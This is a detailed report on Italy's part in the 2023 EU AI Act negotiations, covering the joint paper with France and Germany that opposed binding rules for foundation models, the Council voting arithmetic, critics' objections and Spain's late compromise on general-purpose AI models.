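# Italy in the EU AI Act negotiations and the 2023 joint paper on foundation models

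## What was at stake in the AI Act talks, and what did Italy want?

The AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, is the European Union's law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed it in April 2021, and the EU adopted it in 2024. In November 2023, a few weeks before the decisive round of talks, Italy joined France and Germany in a short paper opposing binding rules for foundation models, the large models behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. This meant that the EU's three most populous countries opposed a plan that the negotiators had thought nearly settled.

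The Act sorts AI by what people use it for. It forbids a few uses, such as scoring citizens on their social behaviour. Other uses, including screening job applicants, count as high-risk. Before selling software for these uses, companies must meet requirements on matters such as data quality, documentation and human oversight. Chatbots and deepfakes are subject to lighter rules on disclosure, and the Act does not regulate most other software. EU officials call this a risk-based approach.

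Foundation models fit badly into such a scheme because they have no single use by which to classify them. They are trained on broad data, and companies can adapt them to many tasks. The same model can suggest recipes in one product and rank job applicants in another. A general-purpose AI system is a product built on a foundation model that can itself serve many purposes, as ChatGPT does using GPT-4. Lawmakers could put the legal duties on the company that built the model or on the company that puts it to a risky use. The builder cannot foresee everything its customers will do with the model, and the customers often cannot see how it was trained and tested. Much of the dispute in 2023 was about how to divide the duties between them.

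The Commission cannot pass a law by itself. The European Parliament, which citizens elect, and the Council, where the member states' governments sit, must agree on one text. Each first adopts its own position, and their negotiators then meet with the Commission in closed talks called trilogues. One government holds the Council's presidency for six months and negotiates on behalf of the rest. Spain held it in the second half of 2023. The presidency may offer only what the other governments allow, so it returns to Coreper, the committee of member states' ambassadors, for a mandate. Civil servants below the ambassadors go through the text in working parties, and staff from all three institutions meet between the political rounds to draft. Little of this happens in public, so much of what outsiders know about a government's position comes from leaks and reporters.

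### From no rules to tiered rules

The Commission's 2021 proposal had no provisions on foundation models. Kohn and van Neerven (2023), in *Will Disagreement Over Foundation Models Put the EU AI Act at Risk?*, trace how successive Council presidencies added some. The Slovenian presidency inserted an article that exempted general-purpose AI unless someone sold or used it for an application the law covered. Under the French presidency in 2022, the Council went further and attached certain duties to general-purpose AI that might be used as a high-risk system or part of one.

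EU governments agreed on their common position, the "general approach", on 6 December 2022 under the Czech presidency. According to the Council of the EU's *General Approach on AI Act* (2022), some of the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose AI systems, but only after the Commission had held a consultation, assessed the impact in detail, and specified in a later legal act how they should apply. The governments approved the position unanimously, including Italy's new government, which had been in office for about six weeks.

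OpenAI had released ChatGPT six days earlier. Within months, ChatGPT had made general-purpose AI familiar to the public, and a plan to decide the details later looked inadequate. On 14 June 2023, the Parliament adopted its own position by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The position included a new Article 28b on foundation models.

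The European Parliament wrote Article 28b to apply to every provider of a foundation model, whatever the model's eventual use, and free and open-source models got no exemption. Before release, a provider would have had to:

- show how it had identified and reduced foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, and document the risks it could not remove;
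- use only datasets that it had examined for suitability and bias;
- reach appropriate levels of performance, predictability, interpretability, safety and cybersecurity, tested with the help of independent experts;
- reduce and measure energy use;
- write documentation and instructions good enough for downstream companies to meet their own duties;
- run a quality management system and register the model in an EU database.

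The provider had to keep the technical documentation for ten years. Makers of models that generate text, images, audio or video also had to build in safeguards against illegal output and publish a summary of the copyrighted material in their training data. Article 28b set no threshold of size or capability, so a start-up with one modest model had the same obligations as OpenAI.

Trilogues began on the day of the Parliament's vote and continued in July and early October. By the fourth round, on 24 October, the Spanish presidency was working on a compromise called the tiered approach, which would place stricter duties on the most powerful models. It had described the plan to the ambassadors a week earlier, in the Council of the EU's *Preparation for the trilogue* (2023).

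All providers of foundation models would document the model and its training, evaluate it with standard tests, give information to companies building on the model and let them test it. For "very capable" models, outside testers vetted by a new EU AI Office would also carry out red-teaming (deliberate attempts to make a model misbehave). Providers of these models would need a system for assessing and reducing risks, and independent auditors would check their compliance. A model would count as very capable if the computing power used to train it passed a threshold, which the presidency proposed to set at the level expected of the strongest models of 2024 and 2025. A provider could contest the label, and the Office could in exceptional cases apply it to a model below the threshold. General-purpose AI systems with very many users, provisionally 10,000 business customers or 45 million end users,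 would face similar testing and risk duties. As a last resort, the Office could suspend a model.

The plan also allowed for a voluntary code of conduct, in which makers of very capable models would write down good practice for managing risk. The code was meant to help companies meet a binding duty. A month later, the joint paper proposed a much larger role for a code of conduct.

The consensus that came out of the 24 October trilogue was provisional, because the Parliament's negotiators had moved towards the Council before the governments had formally approved the compromise. The presidency had put the plan to the ambassadors as a set of "potential landing zones", without legal wording, and had asked only for early feedback. It intended to seek a revised mandate before the trilogue planned for 6 December. Even so, DLA Piper's *EU AI Act update* (2023) describes negotiators who seemed to be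 coming close to agreement, and Kohn and van Neerven likewise write that a deal on the tiered approach initially appeared likely.

Spain put the plan into legal language on 5 November. According to Kohn and van Neerven, the draft required all providers to supply technical documentation and proof that they respected copyright, while the strongest models would also need registration, an assessment of systemic risk and audits. The Council and the Parliament both expected a tiered law but disagreed over who would define "strongest". The Council's draft left this to the Commission, within 18 months of the law's entry into force, while the Parliament wanted the criteria in the Act itself.

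### The Italians involved, and the meeting in Rome

Giorgia Meloni had been Italy's prime minister since October 2022. Adolfo Urso, the minister for enterprises and "Made in Italy", handled industrial policy, and Alessio Butti, an undersecretary in the prime minister's office, was responsible for technological innovation. Another Italian, Brando Benifei, negotiated for the European Parliament. Benifei belonged to the centre-left Democratic Party, which was in opposition in Rome. The Council of the EU recorded in 2021 that the Parliament's internal market committee had chosen Benifei as its rapporteur, the member who steers a law through. Benifei shared the job with Dragoș Tudorache, a Romanian liberal, and argued for the Parliament's position, which often conflicted with the Italian government's.

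On 30 October 2023, six days after the October trilogue, Urso hosted the German economy minister, Robert Habeck, and the French economy minister, Bruno Le Maire, in Rome, along with industry representatives from the three countries. It was the second meeting in this format; the first, in Berlin in June, had dealt with critical raw materials. The joint press release, which appears in the Italian Embassy in Paris's *Italia, Germania e Francia rafforzano la cooperazione sull'intelligenza artificiale*, is mostly about industrial policy. The ministers wanted fewer administrative burdens, simpler procedures for projects spanning several countries, and more venture capital. They backed a European consortium to develop language technologies and foundation models with shared computing capacity. They also welcomed progress on the AI Act and repeated their commitment to an "innovation-friendly and risk-based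 approach".

Only Habeck brought up the rules for general-purpose AI. He said he was "closely aligned" with his Italian and French colleagues on the need for innovation-friendly regulation, "including general purpose AI", and that the Act should set rules "where specific risks arise in application". This is the argument for regulating uses instead of models. Le Maire spoke of investment and of mitigating risks through the coming law. Urso spoke of a "shared vision", of work on national rules, and of the need to act at EU level "hand-in-hand with industry". He also promised to raise the subject at the G7, the group of large advanced economies that Italy would chair in 2024. Decode39's *Italy strengthens AI efforts with France and Germany* adds that Meloni had already named AI governance as a priority for that presidency.

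Habeck's sentence is evidence that Italy leaned towards lighter rules for general-purpose AI by the end of October, but it is a German minister's account of an Italian view. Urso did not mention foundation models, the tiered approach or the Spanish plan in his own statement. The general wish for less red tape is well documented, but it would have been compatible with several versions of the law, including one that placed its heaviest duties on a handful of mostly American companies.

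### Policing and national security

Italy's position is easier to document on a different part of the law. For *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation*, Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann (2025) reviewed more than 100 documents from Coreper meetings on behalf of the investigative journalism team Investigate Europe. They found that Italy sided with France on two questions.

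One issue at stake was national security. In November 2022 the French representative told the other ambassadors that the exclusion of security and defence from the law had to stay "at all costs". France wanted the exclusion to cover any authority acting for national security, not only the military. At a later meeting Italy supported the French position, as did Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria. The position was in line with the Council's general approach of December 2022, which already explicitly excluded national security, defence and military purposes.

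The other was live facial recognition, in which software matches faces in a street or station against a database as people pass. The Act covers this under the term "real-time remote biometric identification". The Parliament had voted to ban it in public spaces without exception. The Commission had proposed letting police use it to pursue people suspected of any of the 32 offences on the European arrest warrant list, and in October 2023 the Spanish presidency suggested cutting these to 16. In late November, according to the minutes, the ambassadors of Italy, France, Cyprus, Estonia, Latvia, Bulgaria and Hungary pressed for a wider list. Maggiore and colleagues quote no Italian ambassador on either subject, and the Italian government did not answer their questions, so the reported minutes show which side Italy took but not why.

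Benifei took the opposite side, telling a mid-November conference of the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, that the Parliament "can't concede too much on law enforcement". According to Henning's *The Member States' Wish List*, Benifei opposed the Council's demands on policing during the December trilogue, while Tudorache seems to have supported them for a time.

The governments that backed France on national security got what they wanted. Article 2(3) of the final law, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2*, excludes AI systems used "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes", whatever kind of body uses them. This is broader than the text the Council tabled during the December trilogue. In the version Henning published, the exclusive-use clause named only military and defence purposes, and a separate sentence protected member states' powers over national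 security. Legal scholars writing on Verfassungsblog expect the exception to be limited in practice, because other laws still apply and national security is hard to separate from ordinary public security.

The Council's December text had expanded the list of crimes to 19 offences, but the final list, in Prighter's *Annex II*, has 16 because negotiators dropped computer crime, arson and trafficking in cultural goods in the last round of talks. Police may use live facial recognition to look for a suspect only if the offence is on the list and carries a maximum sentence of at least four years, as Mishcon de Reya's *Article 5* shows. Separate exceptions cover the search for certain victims and the prevention of imminent threats to life or of terrorist attacks. Italy and its allies avoided the Parliament's total ban, but the final list was no longer than the one Spain had proposed in October.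 Environmental crime and the seizure of aircraft or ships had replaced racism and arson.

### The breakdown of 9 and 10 November

On 9 November, four days after Spain circulated its draft of the tiered approach, government delegates in the Council's working party on telecommunications objected to any rules for foundation models at all. Critics saw the tiers as a "regulation within regulation", as Kohn and van Neerven put it, because they added a second set of rules, for a technology, to a law that was supposed to regulate uses. Companies worried about their ability to compete with American rivals were behind the objections.

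The next day, a Friday, the institutions' staff met for a technical trilogue on foundation models and general-purpose AI. The Parliament's representatives left the room together because the Spanish presidency had no clear mandate to negotiate, Table.Media's *AI Act* (2023) reported. Kai Zenner, an adviser to the German member Axel Voss, was among those who walked out. He told the IAPP the following week that at that moment he would have put the chance of the law passing at "maybe 0% or 10%"; by the time of the interview he was back to even odds. (Kohn and van Neerven place the walkout in the working party itself, but that is a body of the Council, in which the Parliament has no seat.)

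Italy's part in those two days is uncertain. The IAPP's article, written within a week, mentions two member states and names France and Germany as the leaders of the push-back. DLA Piper mentions only "larger member states". Italy appears in accounts from later in the month. Agence Europe's *AI Act, EU Member States to meet on 23 November* lists France, Germany and Italy as opponents of the tiered approach, and Kohn and van Neerven, writing on 29 November, describe a French and German change of course "supported by Italy". By then the three governments had put their names to the joint paper, and reporters may have assumed that Italy had also joined the push-back at the earlier meetings. Most likely, France and Germany led and Italy followed, either at the meeting on 9 November or within days of it.

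### What Italy's votes were worth

Governments adopt a law like the AI Act by qualified majority. According to the Council of the EU's *Qualified majority*, at least 15 of the 27 member states must vote in favour, and those states must hold at least 65% of the EU's population. Four or more states that together hold more than 35% of the population can therefore block a law, but three cannot, however large their populations. An abstention has the same effect as a vote against.

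The Council of the EU's *Council Decision (EU, Euratom) 2022/2518* (2022) gives the population shares for 2023 as 18.59% for Germany, 15.16% for France and 13.32% for Italy. The table shows what different groups of opponents could have done if every other state had voted in favour.

| States voting against | Share of EU population | Could they block? |
|---|---|---|
| Germany, France | 33.75% | No: too few people and too few states |
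| Germany, France, Italy | 47.07% | No: one state short |
| Germany, France, Italy, Malta | 47.19% | Yes |
| Germany, France, Denmark, Malta | 35.18% | Yes |

France and Germany together fell 1.25 percentage points, or about 5.6 million people, short of the population threshold for a blocking minority, and they needed two more states to reach the required four. Italy took them far past the population threshold. Any fourth state would then have been enough, even Malta, with 0.12% of the EU's people, and it could simply have abstained. The Eurasia Group analyst Nick Reiners said at the time, in GZERO Media's *EU AI regulation efforts hit a snag*, that the three countries could form a blocking minority. Strictly, they could not do so alone. The four-state rule is there to keep three big countries from blocking by themselves, as Transport & Environment's *New Council voting means Germany not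 just Europe's reluctant paymaster* observes.

Italy was not indispensable either. As the last row of the table shows, France and Germany could have blocked the law with Denmark and Malta even if Italy voted for it. But they would have had to find and keep two other partners, whereas with Italy they needed only one more country, of any size. No formal vote was due in November, but the numbers still mattered because a presidency has little reason to make a deal with the Parliament that it expects the Council to reject.

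## What did the November 2023 paper propose, and why did Italy sign it?

Italy, France and Germany circulated the joint paper on Saturday 18 November 2023, according to Agence Europe's *Interinstitutional negotiations on AI*. It was a non-paper, a document in which governments state a position without formally committing to it. Member state officials were due to discuss foundation models the following Tuesday, and the next trilogue was less than three weeks away.

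*An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act*, by Italy, France and Germany, is two pages of bullet points, many of them uncontroversial. The three governments welcomed the AI Act, asked for clear definitions and twice praised the Spanish presidency's efforts, but they rejected the tiered approach those efforts had produced.

### Regulating systems instead of models

The governments' central claim was that the risks lie "in the application of AI systems rather than in the technology itself". On this view, a model that can rank job applicants harms nobody until an employer uses it to reject someone, and the Act already had rules for employers' software. The governments therefore wanted the law to separate models from general-purpose AI systems and regulate only the systems. Meyer (2023), in *Europe's quest to lead in AI regulation is in serious doubt*, points out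 that the law would cover ChatGPT but not GPT-4, the model underneath. OpenAI makes both, so it would still have had legal duties, but a company that only supplied models to other businesses would have had far fewer.

The argument does not fit general-purpose systems very well. Like a foundation model, a chatbot has no single application, so a law that covers chatbots as such already regulates something other than a use. The governments wrote only that rules for general-purpose systems seemed "more in line with the risk-based approach", and they proposed no specific duties.

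For foundation models, France, Germany and Italy opposed "un-tested norms" and suggested relying "in the meantime" on "mandatory self-regulation through codes of conduct". They did not say what would follow, although they hoped European technical standards would help the rules keep up with the technology.

### How the scheme would have worked

Each developer would publish a model card for each of its foundation models. A model card is a document describing how a model works, what it is for, where it fails and how it performed in tests. Some developers already published such cards, and the governments wanted to build on the best of them. They gave examples of what a card might contain:

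- the number of parameters, the values that a model learns in training and a rough measure of its size;
- the intended use and potential limitations;
- the results of studies on bias;
- red-teaming to assess the model's security.

The model card was the only mandatory element. It had to contain the information needed to understand the model's functioning, capabilities and limits, and address "some level of transparency and security". The paper worded its other proposals more weakly. An AI governance body "could" help write guidelines and "could" check how developers applied them. Companies would have an easy way to report a developer that broke the code, and the authority should make any suspected violation public.

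The paper proposed no sanctions at first. A system of sanctions "could" follow an observation period, but only if developers had repeatedly broken the code's transparency requirements without correcting the problem. It would first require an analysis of the failures and an assessment of the impact of possible remedies. The Spanish plan had included outside audits and a power to suspend models.

To see how this might have worked, suppose a developer publishes a model card with the number of parameters, the intended uses, the known limits and a study of bias. The card leaves out red-teaming results showing that a simple trick makes the model reveal personal data from its training set. A bank in Milan that has built a tool on the model to assess loan applicants notices the omission and reports it.

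The governance body would first have to ask whether the omission broke the code. Red-teaming is only one of the governments' examples, so the answer would depend on the code and any guidelines. A developer with a vague paragraph about security on its model card could argue that it had addressed "some level" of security. But the governments wanted the body to publish suspected violations as well as proven ones, so it could go public before settling the question, and the developer's other customers would soon hear of the complaint.

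The developer might add the missing results out of embarrassment. That would end the case, since only uncorrected breaches count towards sanctions. The card would then disclose the weakness, but the scheme would not require the developer to fix it.

The paper gives the body no power to fine a developer that refused, demand the results or take the model off the market. The body could keep the complaint public and wait for more reports. After the observation period, if the breaches had continued, officials would analyse what had gone wrong and might set up sanctions. That could take years if it required new EU legislation, and new penalties normally apply only to later conduct, so the developer would probably never pay anything for this refusal.

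The bank would be in a harder position. Assessing a person's creditworthiness is a high-risk use under the AI Act, so the tool has to meet its requirements for accuracy and cybersecurity whether or not the developer cooperates. The bank could test the model itself, require the test results in its contract or find another supplier.

### What would have made the code binding?

The phrase "mandatory self-regulation" is puzzling, since both schemes the governments based it on were voluntary. One was Article 69 of the draft AI Act, on codes of conduct. According to Haziyev's *Negotiating the EU AI Act* (2025), the Commission's 2021 proposal left only low-risk AI to voluntary codes. The joint paper would have extended this light treatment to the foundation models underlying high-risk products.

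The other was a code of conduct for AI developers from the G7, to which Italy, France and Germany all belong. The G7's leaders agreed on it on 30 October, the day of the ministers' meeting in Rome, as part of a process they had begun at their Hiroshima summit in May. ANSA's *G7 reaches agreement on AI code of conduct* (2023) reports that the code is based on eleven principles. They include commitments to reduce risks and misuse, look for vulnerabilities, report incidents, invest in cybersecurity and label AI-generated content. A model card would have covered only some of these commitments. The Commission welcomed the code as a complement to the AI Act's binding rules, but the three governments wanted to follow the code's principles in place of binding rules for foundation models.

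The governments called the card "the mandatory element", which suggests that the Act itself would have obliged every developer to publish one. The card would then have been an ordinary legal duty, and "self-regulation" would only have meant that the industry decided what to put in it. Reuters, whose report appears in Euronews' *EU AI Act*, instead described the commitments as voluntary but binding on the providers that signed up to them. On that reading, a developer could have avoided the whole scheme by not signing.

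The governments also wrote that the observation period would have "a defined duration", but did not say how long it would be. They referred to breaches by developers in the plural, so it is unclear whether repeated breaches by one developer would have been enough to bring in sanctions. They wanted the code to protect models against abuse as well, but did not explain why only breaches of transparency requirements could lead to sanctions. Perhaps they reasoned that an authority can easily check whether a card includes a test result, while judging whether a model is safe would require the untested norms that they opposed.

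### The objection to two tiers

The governments rejected a "two-tier approach for foundation models" in one line, without giving a reason. This seems odd at first, because the stricter tier would have applied mainly to American companies and probably spared European start-ups, at least for a while.

Reuters reported that the three governments wanted the same rules to bind every provider. They feared that if the rules bound only the large ones, customers might trust the smaller European providers less and buy less from them. The argument has some force, since a cautious buyer may well prefer a supplier that has passed an official test. But the Spanish plan exempted smaller providers only from the extra duties, so the basic ones still applied to them.

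It is uncertain how much weight the governments gave this argument. The joint paper does not include it, and neither does Inquirer Technology's *Germany, France, Italy reach pact on future AI regulation* (2023), which carries a version of the Reuters story. The Decoder's *France, Germany and Italy join forces to propose unified AI regulation* includes it but relies on Reuters. German officials may have supplied it, since Reuters quoted no other officials. Reuters also said the Parliament planned to bind only the major providers at first, but the Parliament's Article 28b covered providers of every size. The description fits the Spanish tiers better.

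In DigitalEurope's *Let's give AI in Europe a fighting chance* (2023), published five days after the joint paper, 33 digital industry representatives also objected that nobody could measure whether a model was "very capable" and that the concept would become outdated. The presidency did propose measuring the computing power used in training, but this is only a rough guide to what a model can do. Another worry may have been that a European company that caught up with OpenAI would move into the stricter tier.

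### Mistral and Aleph Alpha

Most explanations of the joint paper focus on two companies, neither of them Italian. Cédric O, an ally of President Emmanuel Macron and France's minister for digital affairs until 2022, co-founded the French start-up Mistral and, according to Meyer, led its lobbying. ITPro's *France, Germany, and Italy align themselves on AI regulation* reports that O had warned that the AI Act could kill Mistral because European start-ups lacked the resources to comply with rules on developing foundation models. The German government championed Aleph Alpha, which had received money from large German companies including SAP and Bosch.

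Meyer treats these connections as a likely motive for the two governments. The case is circumstantial, but it fits what is known of their wider policies. Haziyev finds that France wanted to build up European champions in general-purpose AI and depend less on foreign technology. German ministers defended the paper openly. Volker Wissing, the digital minister, told Reuters that Europe had to regulate applications, not technology, "if we want to play in the top AI league worldwide".

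A contributor to Verfassungsblog (2023) went further and wrote that all three governments had acted under pressure from companies such as Aleph Alpha and Mistral. This is hard to accept for Italy without more evidence, because it does not explain why the Italian government would have given in to a German and a French company.

### Italy's reasons

No Italian minister is known to have explained publicly why Italy signed, and the accounts of the lobbying do not name an Italian counterpart to Mistral or Aleph Alpha. Some Italian companies did favour the governments' position. Anitec-Assinform, an Italian association of digital companies, signed the DigitalEurope statement, which supported "recent moves by Member States" to limit the rules for foundation models to transparency. But Confindustria, Italy's main business federation, was undecided. Its European umbrella group, BusinessEurope, criticised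 the proposed rules for general-purpose AI on 29 November, but a footnote in BusinessEurope's *The AI Act's Final Stretch* (2023) records that Confindustria's members had found no common position on the issues. The Italian government was therefore not passing on an agreed demand from Italian business.

It is also unclear whether the scheme suited Italy's economy. In May 2024, Urso, the enterprises minister, told a Senate committee that Italy was a manufacturing country with many small and medium-sized firms, and that the task was to spread the use of AI (Senato della Repubblica, *Indagine conoscitiva sull'utilizzo delle tecnologie digitali e dell'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). Binding duties on developers could help firms that build on other companies' models, as they would have helped the bank in Milan, but could also hurt these firms by making models more expensive or keeping them out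 of Europe. The Italian government may have thought the harm would outweigh the benefit, but it did not publish any such reasoning.

Urso's call for binding rules in early November complicates matters. On 1 November he attended the AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in Britain, where he was to join sessions on the misuse of AI models, according to Decode39's *AI, innovation and industry. Urso in London (waiting for Meloni)*. Business24 reported that he called there for "binding rules on complex systems" ("normative vincolanti sui sistemi complessi"). He wanted the rules to ensure that risks were analysed in advance and responsibilities were clear. He added that complex systems had already shown abilities that surprised their developers.

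Seventeen days later, Italy signed a joint paper opposing binding rules for foundation models. The two positions are compatible if by "systems" Urso meant finished products such as chatbots, which the law would still have covered under the paper's proposal. But unexpected abilities arise in the model, and a preliminary risk analysis is close to what the Parliament wanted from model developers. Either Urso was speaking imprecisely or the government had not yet settled its view.

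Urso and Butti, the innovation undersecretary, commented together on 9 December, after the negotiators had reached a deal. They called it a significant step and promised that Italy would keep asking for "a simple and clear regulatory framework" that balanced technological progress with ethical principles and citizens' rights. In the statement as reported in ANSA's *AI agreement significant step forward say Urso, Butti* (2023), they neither defended the joint paper nor mentioned foundation models. In the Senate the following May, Urso named the Rome meeting and Bletchley Park as important stages in shaping the rules for European companies, but did not mention the joint paper.

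The closest thing to an official rationale is a short account of the government's negotiating position in Senato della Repubblica and Camera dei deputati's *Conferenza sull'intelligenza artificiale* (2024). The Italian parliament's research staff prepared this briefing in January 2024 for members travelling to a conference in Brussels. According to the briefing, Italy had always supported common rules, with duties and penalties in proportion to the risk, but wanted Europe to keep pace with the United States and China. It favoured letting companies assess their own AI systems with the help of guidelines or examples, and wanted duties that were not too heavy, above all for smaller firms. It also feared that narrow definitions of general-purpose systems would soon be out of date.

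The joint paper agrees with much of this, especially the preference for self-assessment. But Italy did not want light rules everywhere. According to the same briefing, it was open to assessments of AI's impact on fundamental rights and asked for software that assists judges to be classified as high-risk. The researchers also reported that when the three ministers met in Rome on 30 October, they discussed foundation models, the exclusion of policing and national security, and the classification of high-risk systems. The joint press release barely mentioned these subjects. The briefing presents the joint paper as the outcome of that meeting, but gives no reason specific to Italy for signing it.

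Reports from the time mostly describe Italy as supporting France. Euractiv, in an extract in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *EU* (2023), described opposition from France "which gained support from Germany and Italy". Briganti (2023), writing for the Italian news agency ANSA in *Uphill road in negotiations on European AI rules*, called the issue "dear in particular" to Macron. The joint paper lists Italy first, but this may only be because Italy was the host in Rome. In the key sentence, the governments oppose "instoring" new norms. The word resembles the French *instaurer* and the Italian *instaurare*, both meaning "to introduce", which hints that Germany did not write the sentence.

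Italy may also have signed because it was about to chair the G7, which gave it an interest in making the G7's code the basis of European policy. At Bletchley Park, Urso called the code a step in the right direction and announced that Italy would propose a "salto di qualità" (a leap forward) on the Hiroshima process in 2024. He also hoped for "a new global alliance, as for the climate" on rules for AI, in remarks that ANSA (2023) published on 3 November. However, no Italian official is on record as giving this reason for signing, and Italy could have promoted the code just as well alongside binding rules, as the Commission did.

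Italy may also have signed to support France and Germany. Its ministers had spent months building up three-way cooperation with them, and Italian and German ministers were due to discuss AI again in Berlin four days after the paper. France and Italy also agreed on national security and facial recognition, so Italy could have backed France on foundation models in return for help on policing. Such bargains are normal in the Council, but there is no direct evidence of this one.

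## What did critics say, and what did the December 2023 deal decide?

Brando Benifei, the Italian negotiating for the European Parliament, responded within five days of the joint paper. He told Briganti of ANSA that the three governments' proposal contained "no incentive to respect self-imposed rules". He said Parliament would not accept "light self-regulation for the most powerful models" and that he wanted clear obligations backed by sanctions. He pointed to OpenAI, whose board had dismissed the chief executive, Sam Altman, on 17 November and reinstated him within days. Voluntary commitments depend on the people who run a company, and for much of that week it was unclear who would run OpenAI.

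Jascha Bareis made a similar point in Verfassungsblog's *BigTech's Efforts to Derail the AI Act* (2023), asking how a rule could be mandatory without enforcement or sanctions. Bareis also wrote that the scheme had no external check. That goes too far, because the governments had suggested a role for a governance body. A developer that sells to banks or hospitals has good reason to fear a public complaint.

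But a developer loses little by publishing a card unless it admits to a serious flaw, which may do it a lot of harm. Benifei's objection applies mainly to such admissions. Bareis added that social media companies had taken responsibility for hate speech only after lawmakers regulated them. The prospect of later sanctions might have influenced AI developers more if the governments had set a date for the sanctions.

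### The burden on smaller companies

On 26 November, a large part of Italy's AI research community asked the government for binding rules. In *Lettera aperta della comunità scientifica per la regolamentazione dei modelli generativi*, Giannotti, Pedreschi, Bengio and colleagues (2023) noted that large companies outside Europe make most of the big models, while Italian and other European firms build products on them and would be responsible for those products under the AI Act. Without rules for the developers, they argued, a small firm would carry the whole responsibility without controlling the model inside its product. It could not guarantee that the product was robust or transparent, because it could not check.

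The signatories concluded that rules for developers would protect European industry, because a few large companies would have to provide the information and safeguards that thousands of smaller ones needed. They wanted "snella ma certa" (lean but certain) regulation. They said model cards and voluntary codes were insufficient, "as experience has amply shown", but gave no examples.

Nine associations and institutions signed, including AIxIA, the Italian Association for Artificial Intelligence, and the FAIR foundation, which belongs to a research partnership under Italy's national recovery plan. More than a hundred researchers signed individually. Most worked in Italy, but Yoshua Bengio of the University of Montreal and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, two of the best-known figures in the field, also signed. At least one supporter was helping to develop a model rather than only using other companies'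 models. Roberto Navigli of Sapienza University in Rome, who also signed, coordinated FAIR's project on an Italian large language model.

Giannotti and colleagues ended their letter by urging the Italian government to "continue" working for an AI Act with clear rules for generative models, although the government had signed a paper against such rules eight days earlier. They did not mention that paper, but they rejected both of its main instruments.

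Some small businesses agreed with the scientists. According to Baracchi Bonvicini's *The fight for the AI Act*, the European Digital SME Alliance, which represents 45,000 of them, had advised Europe's leaders to regulate foundation models. Two months before it backed the joint paper, even the German industry federation BDI had asked, in *Towards innovation-open AI-regulation* (2023), for "an even distribution of burdens" along the AI supply chain.

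Italy, France and Germany had anticipated this problem and wrote that codes of conduct would ensure the necessary "flow of information in the value chain". A firm does not need to control a model if it knows enough to choose a suitable one and test it. DigitalEurope's statement similarly called for companies to divide the responsibilities among themselves. This could work between firms of similar size, but a start-up with ten employees has little chance of negotiating special terms with Google.

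The same associations argued for fewer rules, citing Commission data suggesting that a firm with 50 employees could pay well over €300,000 to put a single AI product on the market under the Act. But the joint paper would have kept the rules for high-risk products, and better information from model developers might have made those rules cheaper to follow.

Other critics questioned the governments' premise that the risks lie in how people use AI. The AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, had argued earlier in 2023 that some harm occurs while a company is developing a model. One of its examples, TIME reported, was the violation of people's privacy when developers collect training data, a harm that later rules about a chatbot or a hiring tool cannot undo.

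But European data protection law already applied to training data, and the three governments had described the AI Act as a complement to that law. Briganti reported that Italy's data protection authority, which is independent of the government, had just begun investigating whether websites were protecting personal data from mass collection for AI training. Existing law therefore covered at least part of this harm, though it did not cover testing models for dangerous capabilities.

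### Whose interests did the paper serve?

Corporate Europe Observatory's *Big Tech lobbying should not derail the AI Act* blamed the three governments' position on lobbying by large technology companies. The group, which monitors lobbying in Brussels, noted that the heads of Google, OpenAI and Microsoft had come to Europe to meet senior politicians. It calculated that 86% of senior Commission officials' meetings on AI in 2023 were with industry. That figure is weak evidence about the three governments, because it covers only the Commission, which ended up supporting binding rules for models. The lobbying by Mistral and Aleph Alpha is better evidence, but only for France and Germany.

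Agnès Callamard, secretary general of Amnesty International, told the three governments not to give in to the industry's claim that the law would stifle innovation, according to Agence Europe's *'AI Act', European co-legislators still looking for solutions to break deadlock*. Baracchi Bonvicini, who headed AI4People, an institute that had helped shape European debate on AI ethics, asked Meloni, Macron and German Chancellor Olaf Scholz to act "as statespeople and not as average politicians".

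Don't Spy EU's *Italy sides up with France and Germany against the AI Act* reports that the Italian campaign wrote to members of the government and parliament and to Italy's representatives in Brussels. The Good Lobby, Privacy Network, StraLI, Period Think Tank and Gender & Policy Insights joined the appeal. The campaigners could see why France and Germany might want to protect their companies, but not why Italy would help. They thought Italy should support its many open-source software firms instead. No public reply from the government is known.

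Medef and BDI, the main French and German business federations, also supported the joint paper in a letter to legislators, according to Don't Spy EU. They wanted the Act to focus on general-purpose AI systems and high-risk uses, and to give model developers only basic transparency duties. They worried that describing training data would expose trade secrets.

On 27 November, six technology associations used BSA's *Joint Industry Statement on the EU AI Act* (2023) to complain of "diverging and unclear scopes and definitions". Agence Europe reports that they wanted "co-regulation", in which public authorities and companies share the work of making rules, rather than pure self-regulation.

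Confindustria's members had not agreed on a common position by late November 2023. In February 2024, Confindustria told the Chamber of Deputies that it spoke for the companies that would use AI, and it left the technical analysis to other associations (Confindustria, *Audizione nell'ambito dell'indagine conoscitiva sull'intelligenza artificiale*, 2024). Those companies had reasons to want models that were both cheap and well documented.

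The industry's lobbyists had a reasonable argument. In 2023 there was no settled way to measure whether a model was safe, so a developer legally required to reach an "appropriate" level of safety would have had to guess what that meant and pay lawyers and testers to defend the guess. OpenAI could afford this more easily than a new European company. DigitalEurope warned against regulating such companies "out of existence before they get a chance to scale".

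This argument works well against the Parliament's Article 28b, which applied to developers of every size. The three governments also opposed the tiers in the Spanish plan, but the argument is much weaker there because the tiers would have spared small developers most of the untested duties.

### Spain's compromise

By late November, the Parliament's negotiators were willing to include a code if it came with binding duties. They wanted all developers to give technical information to the companies using their models. Developers whose models posed systemic risks would also have duties on testing, cybersecurity and environmental impact. However, Agence Europe reported that at a technical meeting on 27 November, the Spanish presidency said it did not intend to go beyond codes of conduct, and the meeting ended without progress.

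The next day, the presidency sent the ambassadors a text that did go further. Council of the EU's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) describes it reassuringly as containing "only very limited obligations", but the duties were binding. Every provider of a general-purpose AI model, the new name for a foundation model, would have to:

- evaluate the model with standard methods;
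- keep technical documentation and give companies building on the model the information they needed;
- have a policy for complying with copyright law and publish a summary of the training data;
- make sure that software could detect the model's output as artificial.

Providers of models with systemic risk would also have to assess and reduce those risks, report serious incidents and protect their models against cyberattacks. The presidency proposed that a model would fall into this category if its training used more than 10²⁶ computing operations or if it had at least 10,000 registered business users in the EU.

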